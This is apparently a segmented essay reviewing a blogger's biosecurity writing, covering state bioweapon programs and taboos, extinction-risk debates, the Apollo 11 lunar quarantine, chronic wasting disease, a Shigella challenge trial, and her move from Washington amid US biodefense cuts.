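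For biological weapons, Ray points to the Soviet program, which broke the 1972 treaty, and to Iraq's. Both governments hid their programs, so the norm presumably still constrained them somewhat. Ray worries most that a state might openly declare or use such weapons. Ray expects this would provoke a stronger response than past violations but also badly damage the taboo.

Ray doesn't discuss a problem that the chemical comparison creates for the taboo filter. Both of Ray's hypotheses apply to poison gas about as well as to germs, yet states have used gas far more often. A shared taboo can't explain that difference, so at least part of it must come from something particular to biological weapons, such as their difficulty or poor military value.

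### The unfinished half

Ray planned to discuss military value next. The series index lists a part called "The shadow of nuclear weapons" and a conclusion on open questions, and in the taboo post Ray promises to discuss whether the absence of biological weapons is "a purely strategic decision". Ray seems never to have published either part. The blog's archive for the series and Ray's list on the Effective Altruism Forum each contain five posts. After the taboo post, Ray wrote about a mystery involving biodefense-themed Twitter accounts and then published a collection of links, Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Internet Harvest (2019, 1)* (2019).

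Ray begins the nuclear argument in the published posts. She observes that Britain, the United States and Iraq, the three countries that wanted biological weapons mainly for retaliation, all had nuclear weapons or were pursuing them. Britain and the United States later relied on their nuclear weapons and gave up the biological ones. This fits poorly with the popular description of biological weapons as "the poor man's nuclear weapon".

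*Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2004), which Ray cites, helps explain why a nuclear power might lose interest in biological weapons. These weapons appear very cheap. A 1969 United Nations study estimated that causing civilian casualties over a square kilometer would cost $1 with biological weapons, $800 with nuclear ones and $2,000 with conventional ones, though nobody knows how it arrived at these numbers. But a biological attack depends heavily on surprise, because a defender who knows what is coming can organize medical measures that reduce its effect. A deterrent has to be visible to work, and a state that reveals enough about its biological weapons to frighten an enemy also helps that enemy prepare, whereas advance warning does little to protect a city from a nuclear missile.

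Koblentz doesn't find this reassuring. He thinks the weapons favor the attacker and spread easily to governments that want to upset the existing order, and that the secrecy around them makes international politics less stable.

### Problems with "no close calls"

Ray's own evidence contradicts the more tentative claim. Ray reports that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Americans loaded aircraft, without authorization, with weapons containing a virus that causes a flu-like illness, and says the incident "seems to have come very close to real battlefield usage". Someone whose job was to follow American biological warfare work also recalled, in an interview with Web of Stories, that the virus was in planes in Florida "for deployment against Cuba". Ellsberg's book is full of incidents like this. Ray could still say that there was no close call with a weapon designed to kill, but even that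 is uncertain. Ray writes that Iraq "actually deployed" lethal weapons, while listing them as never used. If Iraq had filled munitions in the field in 1991, and its leader intended to retaliate under some circumstances, then whether Iraq used them may have depended partly on what its enemies chose to do.

The series also contradicts the 2017 review, in which Ray wrote that the American program never produced a working weapon. In 2019, Ray lists twelve finalized American weapons and a stockpile, but still uses the review as the chapter on difficulty. The later account is better, and it limits how much difficulty can explain, since the United States clearly had weapons it could load onto a plane.

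Outsiders also don't know about some programs and incidents. Much of what Ray reports about the Soviet program comes from the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former senior official in it, and Ray describes the details on France and Israel as scarce. Several states were suspected of having programs when Ray wrote. Koblentz argues that governments tend to misjudge each other's biological programs, and notes that some of the agents Iraq and the Soviet Union chose surprised American experts. Ray allows that some uses may have gone unnoticed. Close calls would be much harder to find because they leave no victims. An attack that killed thousands would be harder to hide, so the claim that large attacks have been rare is much safer than the claim that close calls have been rare.

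Biological weapons can also kill people by accident, even if a state never uses them in war. By Ray's account, the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war. But in a comment on the series, Ray mentions the anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons facility at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people in 1979, and thinks there may have been other accidental releases.

### What the record shows about extinction

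The biggest gap is between governments and small groups. Ray's published posts describe two filters, difficulty and taboo. Difficulty would also hinder a small group, but a taboo is unlikely to stop someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics early, builds on this point in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023). He accepts that the record looks mild. No individual or small group has killed more people with a biological weapon than the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, and even the September 11 attacks killed about 3,000, far fewer than the worst dam failures or pandemics. He expects the future to be different because making a catastrophic pathogen will require less and less skill and money, which will bring in people with other motives. Terrorists use fear for political ends, but Kaufman is more worried about a few capable,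 patient people who believe the world would be better without humans. A small attack would cause suffering without serving their purpose, so one would expect them to be absent from past statistics even if they exist.

That is a good reason not to extrapolate from past attacks. It also means that even a very long period without attacks could be only weak evidence against Kaufman's view. The argument therefore depends on whether the barriers are falling that far and whether such people would act, and Kaufman offers little evidence on either.

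The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people who warn of extinction have generally failed to provide such evidence. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023) examines the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord stresses the size of the Soviet program, with its thousands of scientists and tons of stockpiled agents, but leaves out how little it achieved. Thorstad quotes an expert who judged that the Soviets never had a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of even a battle. Ord also cites Aum Shinrikyo as a group that wanted to destroy humanity, which Thorstad says is false. Thorstad also objects that Ord offers a question instead of an argument when he asks what will happen once such groups can make a pandemic.

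Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk from terrorism at about 1.4 in a million a year, or roughly 1 in 9,000 over 80 years. That is some 300 times lower than Ord's estimate, which also includes states and accidents. States and accidents would have to be far more dangerous than terrorists to make up the difference.

Thorstad shows that Ord's number has little support, but not that the risk is tiny. The Soviet example is also less reassuring than it looks. An army rejects diseases it can't aim or stop, but those are the diseases that would threaten everyone. One reader also objected that Ord's forecast runs to 2100, and that today's evidence about amateur biology can't show what amateurs will be able to do in 2085.

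Ray's series fits Thorstad's skepticism about the past but doesn't rule out Kaufman's fear about the future. The LessWrong post *guess i was wrong about aixbio risks* applied Ray's phrase to individuals and concluded that AI had made the danger greater than its author had thought. The author largely withdrew that revision after finding a misreading of the key paper.

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviews biosecurity practitioners whose explanation is close to the strategic one Ray never finished. They say biological weapons are hard to make and also bad weapons, because an attacker can't time or aim a virus, and vaccinating one's own side reveals the plan. Guns, bombs and cyberattacks suit almost any ordinary purpose better. Kaufman's imagined attackers don't have an ordinary purpose, so for them the remaining barrier is ability. When Olvera asked two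 experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse a viral genome, one estimated thousands or tens of thousands, and the other estimated 40 to 70.

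## Later work, leaving Washington and the prospect of powerful AI

After the series on state weapons programs, Ray's longer biosecurity posts were mostly about unintended dangers, including germs from the moon.

### Guarding against moon germs

In *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, published in January 2024 with funding from Open Philanthropy, Ray asks how the American government came to spend millions of dollars on an entirely hypothetical danger. When the Apollo 11 astronauts returned in July 1969, NASA quarantined them for 21 days, along with their spacecraft and rocks. Few scientists expected life on the moon, but nobody had examined fresh lunar material on Earth before, and a microbe that could grow here might do permanent damage. Specialists call this risk back contamination, as opposed to forward contamination, in which a spacecraft carries Earth's microbes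 to another world.

Scientists first worried about forward contamination, the contamination of other worlds from Earth. In 1957 the biologist Joshua Lederberg feared that a Soviet nuclear explosion on the moon would ruin it for research, and he began pressing the National Academy of Sciences to prevent such losses. A few scientists later considered the opposite danger, that material from space could contaminate Earth. NASA still had no plan for this in 1963, when Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about it at a budget hearing. The next year, 30 representatives of federal agencies and universities met and agreed unanimously that precautions were necessary. The Public Health Service then insisted on taking part and gained the power to certify NASA's laboratory and procedures.

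That power mattered when Congress left the laboratory out of NASA's budget in 1966. Some members asked why NASA couldn't use an existing building. NASA spent two weeks reviewing 27 of them and found that only Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons laboratory, met every requirement. But using it would have disrupted all the other work there. Congress then provided $8.1 million, which covered only construction. By Ray's figures, that is about 0.03 percent of what Apollo cost through 1969.

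In the new laboratory in Houston, technicians handled the lunar rocks in sealed glove boxes, which the American weapons program had pioneered for dangerous pathogens. They exposed plants, mice, fish, clams, shrimp and cell cultures to lunar material and watched for signs of disease. An earlier protocol also included alligators, and Ray was sorry to find that they were not on the final list. Planners set aside 1.2 kilograms, about 5 percent of the expected amount, for these tests, over the objections of researchers who wanted the rock for other work.

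The quarantine was weakest at splashdown. NASA had planned to lift the sealed capsule out of the water with the crew inside. Engineers then calculated that the air inside could get dangerously hot unless the capsule vented it, and someone noticed that no ship's crane could safely lift the capsule with people in it. So the capsule vented into the open air, and the astronauts, wearing isolation suits, climbed out into a raft. The suits turned out to have seawater inside, so they had probably leaked. At the laboratory, gloves burst and several technicians had to join the astronauts in quarantine. The plan was to break quarantine in a fire or medical emergency.

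Ray says it is impossible to know whether all this would have worked, but that it might have failed against something like an Earth pathogen or a hardy free-living organism. Failure seems more likely than "might" suggests, because an organism that could travel through the air and survive outdoors would have escaped before the astronauts reached quarantine.

Ray's conclusions are mostly about how the Apollo precautions came to exist, and they are somewhat at odds with the 2017 post on American biodefense, which relayed the Blue Ribbon panel's complaint that too many agencies shared responsibility. Ray thinks it probably helped that two separate groups cared about contamination, because the laboratory might have been dropped if both had lost interest at once. An outside agency that could withhold approval also kept NASA from giving up the idea when its engineers had other priorities. A single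 leader can settle disputes faster, but may do so by dropping the precaution.

The moon was also an unusually easy case because NASA knew when the danger would arrive and who would be carrying it, and controlled the only way in. A government preparing for an unknown pandemic has none of these advantages. Ray offers no general rule for how much to spend on an unlikely catastrophe. Ray also found no sign that anyone at the time was thinking explicitly about human extinction. The people involved compared the danger to smallpox in the Americas or to invasive species.

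### Deer prions

Ray's 2023 post *Will the growing deer prion epidemic spread to humans?* is about chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease of deer caused by a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold. According to Scientific American's *Stopping the Latest Outbreak Threat*, people first noticed the disease in captive deer in Colorado in 1967, and it has since reached at least 32 states and four Canadian provinces. Ray writes that a virus spreading through deer like this, and surviving in cooked meat, would be cause for alarm, and explains why a prion is less alarming.

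Ray infers from how prions and viruses replicate that prions evolve more slowly, adding "I'm pretty sure, at least." A virus carries genes, which the host's cells copy along with many of their mutations, so viruses can change in many ways. A prion has no genes and replicates only by forcing other proteins into its own shape. A new shape can spread only if it is stable and can also be forced onto other proteins, and few changes meet both conditions.

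The same mechanism makes it hard for prions to move between species. All mammals have similar versions of the protein, but a difference of one amino acid (one link in the protein chain) can make an animal strongly resistant. Ray compares the proteins to toy bricks of two sizes that only sometimes fit together.

Mad cow disease did spread to humans, and Ray uses it to estimate the odds that an exposed person gets sick. About two million British cattle were infected, and most of them entered the food supply. Ray reasons that practically everyone who ate beef in Britain between about 1985 and 1996 was exposed. Only around 200 people got sick. If 50 million people ate infected beef, that is one case for every 250,000 people.

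Ray concludes that the current form of chronic wasting disease does not infect people, and that a new variant someday could but would probably spread to humans poorly. Ray suggests that people who can easily avoid venison from affected areas might want to, but adds that "the odds are in your favor." If the disease did start infecting people, Ray expects the main public problem to be blood donation, since donors could carry it for decades without knowing. It would not spread by coughing or touch, assuming it behaved like the prion diseases people already get.

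One reader objected that mad cow disease is a poor guide because its prions stay mostly in the brain and spine, while the deer prions also turn up in muscle, saliva and blood. Ray's post describes this difference, but its reassuring number still comes from mad cow disease. People who eat infected venison may swallow more prions than people who ate infected beef. Another reader pointed out that scrapie, a prion disease of sheep, has been around since at least 1732 and isn't thought to have infected anyone. Ray replied that this is less comforting for the deer disease, which is only decades old and could still produce strains that people have never encountered.

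Ray writes "We checked" of the claim that today's strain of chronic wasting disease can't infect people. That is a bit too confident for a disease that might take decades to cause symptoms, and in a test tube the deer prion can convert a little of the human protein. But Science News' *Can humans get chronic wasting disease from deer?* describes a later study that partly supports Ray's claim. It used brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and suggested that deer prions have difficulty infecting human brains.

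Ray thinks officials are already doing much of what they should by tracking chronic wasting disease and testing deer killed by hunters. Ray would add research on prion tests and treatments, and closer attention to deer farms, where up to 90 percent of animals can be infected once an outbreak starts.

### The dysentery trial

In the summer of 2024, Ray took part in a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. *I got dysentery so you don't have to* describes the experience. About 16 people stayed on a University of Maryland ward in Baltimore. Some received bacteriophages, the viruses Ray had studied as an undergraduate, and the rest were controls. Everyone then drank a solution containing about 1,300 *Shigella* bacteria, though as few as 10 can cause illness. Ray fell ill about two days later, got antibiotics within hours, and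 went home nine days after arriving.

The post makes a practical case for such trials. Normally, researchers have to find people who already have a disease and persuade them to try something new, which would be very difficult in the United States because *Shigella* infections are uncommon there. But the illness comes on fast and antibiotics cure it, so researchers can infect a small group, see who gets sick, and stop the experiment before anyone is in real danger.

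Ray says that dysentery kills about 70,000 people a year, 30,000 of them children under five, and that almost all the victims are very poor. The post gives no source for these figures, and Ray warns readers elsewhere in it to be careful "every time anyone tells you a number." Antibiotic resistance is making the disease harder to treat, so Ray wants alternatives such as phages. Phages attack only particular bacteria and have few side effects, but they are less stable than antibiotics, and doctors have to match them to the infection.

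The evidence that phages work is mixed. Ray cites a review that found them effective in 17 studies from the 1920s to the 1940s but not in four modern clinical trials. Ray guessed that the phages kept about half the people on the ward well, but that is one participant's impression of a very small trial.

A vaccine trial is better evidence for the method. El-Khorazaty, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of WRSs2, a live attenuated Shigella sonnei vaccine*, vaccinated healthy American adults with a weakened form of one *Shigella* species, then infected them to test whether the vaccine worked. No *Shigella* vaccine had yet been licensed. ReachMD's *Shigella Vaccine Shows Promise in Phase 2 Human Challenge Trial* (2026) reports that two doses were about 89 percent effective. The researchers lowered the dose after six vaccinated people had fairly severe reactions. They still have to test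 the vaccine in children where the disease is common. Researchers can therefore use a challenge trial to decide whether a vaccine deserves a large study, but they still need to run that study.

Challenge trials may be less useful against the catastrophes that first drew Ray to biosecurity. A new pathogen might have no cure, in which case researchers couldn't offer volunteers the protection that made this trial acceptable. Ray doesn't claim otherwise. Ray wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum of joining to help the research and to earn $4,000.

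### Leaving Washington

Ray announced the move from Washington to rural California in *Eukaryote Skips Town*, posted on 26 March 2025. Ray had spent seven years in the area, first for the biodefense degree and then looking for a permanent job in policy or the governance of new technology. Ray never found one and instead did contract research and writing, much of it on biosecurity. Ray says the move does not mean leaving the field, but wryly qualifies this: "only to the degree that I was ever actually in biosecurity."

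One reason Ray left Washington was the change of administration. Ray had been applying for junior research jobs at think tanks, nonprofits and federal agencies, and expected that over the next four years these jobs would either disappear or attract crowds of well-qualified people who had lost other work. Ray was appalled that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was running the federal health department, and wrote that American public health was being "broken into pieces with big hammers." Ray concluded that the next four years were not a great time to enter biosecurity, but thought that someone knowledgeable might repair the damage afterward, or that a deadly bird flu outbreak in people might revive the political will to fight disease.

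Ray did not break with effective altruism over any of this. Ray went into biosecurity for utilitarian reasons, to do the most good, and was "still completely on board with all of that." The post describes the stakes in biosecurity as the future of humanity, or at least of some of it.

Ray was reluctant to turn the story into advice, calling it "a sample size of 1" from someone who didn't know what had gone wrong. Someone similar but slightly luckier or more ambitious might have succeeded, and Ray knew people who had. For readers who wanted advice anyway, Ray tentatively recommended another essay, whose advice to people interested in policy is to become experts in something specific and boring. Ray's caution is sensible, because one person's difficulty finding a job is weak evidence about how much good biosecurity work can do, and only slightly better evidence about anyone else's chances of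 being hired.

### Powerful AI

AI was another of Ray's reasons for leaving. "I think very intelligent AI might dramatically change the world very soon," Ray wrote. Ray barely argues for this in the post, mentioning that many very smart people expect things to get strange soon and then saying the subject is too large to cover there. Ray also admits to possibly being "totally wrong", and would love to write an essay in 20 years about how everything turned out fine and Ray had been caught up in the hype.

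The prospect of powerful AI affected Ray's personal plans. If the world might soon change completely, "enjoying the old world order while it lasts" was a reason to live somewhere else. Ray does not say that AI is a greater danger than pandemics, or that people should leave biosecurity to work on AI. The post also does not mention AI helping anyone make a biological weapon, the question behind the trials of chatbots and novices.

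That is a coherent reason to move. But if AI is likely to transform the world within a few years, waiting out a bad four-year period in a biosecurity career is riskier than Ray's remarks about public health suggest, because the chance to repair things may come too late. Ray doesn't try to reconcile the two forecasts.

### What happened to American biodefense

The forecast about federal work soon looked accurate. On 27 March 2025, the day after Ray's post, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut 10,000 jobs. Together with earlier departures, the cuts would shrink its staff from 82,000 to 62,000.

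Drug and vaccine development, which Ray had discussed at length in 2017, also lost support. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the administration's 2026 budget proposal would cut $361 million from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the office Ray had cited as a success. Congress decides the office's final budget, but in August 2025 the health department said it was winding down 22 of the office's mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. Ray had recommended RNA vaccines, among other technologies, as defenses against unfamiliar pathogens.

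In 2022, Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, which partly provided the central authority the Blue Ribbon panel wanted. But leadership remained fragile because the office still needed people to run it, and Gerald Parker, the senior White House biosecurity official, resigned in July 2025.

In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding in certain foreign countries for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The order also suspended federal funding for such work elsewhere until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 oversight rules. Some people who worry about engineered pandemics had wanted tighter limits for years. Ray's image of hammers doesn't fit this part of the administration's policy, but Ray was writing about public health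 and had made no forecast about research rules.

Private investment most clearly complicates Ray's forecast about jobs. The same essay on the future of biosecurity lists three young companies and the money they had raised: Valthos with $30 million, Red Queen Bio with $15 million, and Aclid, which builds tools for screening DNA orders, with $4 million. Ray's forecast covered think tanks, nonprofits and government, so these companies don't contradict it, but they offer another way into the field. That route may be narrow, because the essay identifies no clear buyer for their products. The usual buyers are the federal agencies whose budgets are at risk.

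Ray's four-year period also has more than two years left. The cuts show that federal biodefense was a bad place to look for work in 2025, but not that nobody should have entered the field. People who start training during a bad period may be ready when hiring resumes.

### Writing since the move

Ray has kept writing about disease. A late 2025 post, *The rare, deadly virus lurking in the Southwest US, and the bigger picture*, covers Sin Nombre virus. People catch the virus from deer mice, and it kills about 40 percent of those known to have it. Ray argues that biosecurity has to include the natural world because the "vast majority" of human diseases come from animals. The Blue Ribbon panel had made a similar point about emerging diseases.

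Ray suspected that one rural California county had so many cases because mice move into its sheds and empty vacation houses. Ray then checked this idea against counties in Colorado and New Mexico and reported that they didn't clearly fit it.

Since leaving Washington, Ray does not appear to have published a fuller account of AI risk or a new assessment of biodefense policy. *Updates from Inkhaven 2* (April 2026) describes Ray advising writers at a blogging residency and investigating whether the urge to have sex is older than the urge to breathe.

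In November 2025, Ray recalled that very few people had cared about the 2017 summary of the Blue Ribbon report, but that a major biosecurity funder had offered thanks for it at an event. The funder had wanted to know what the report said without reading all 83 pages.
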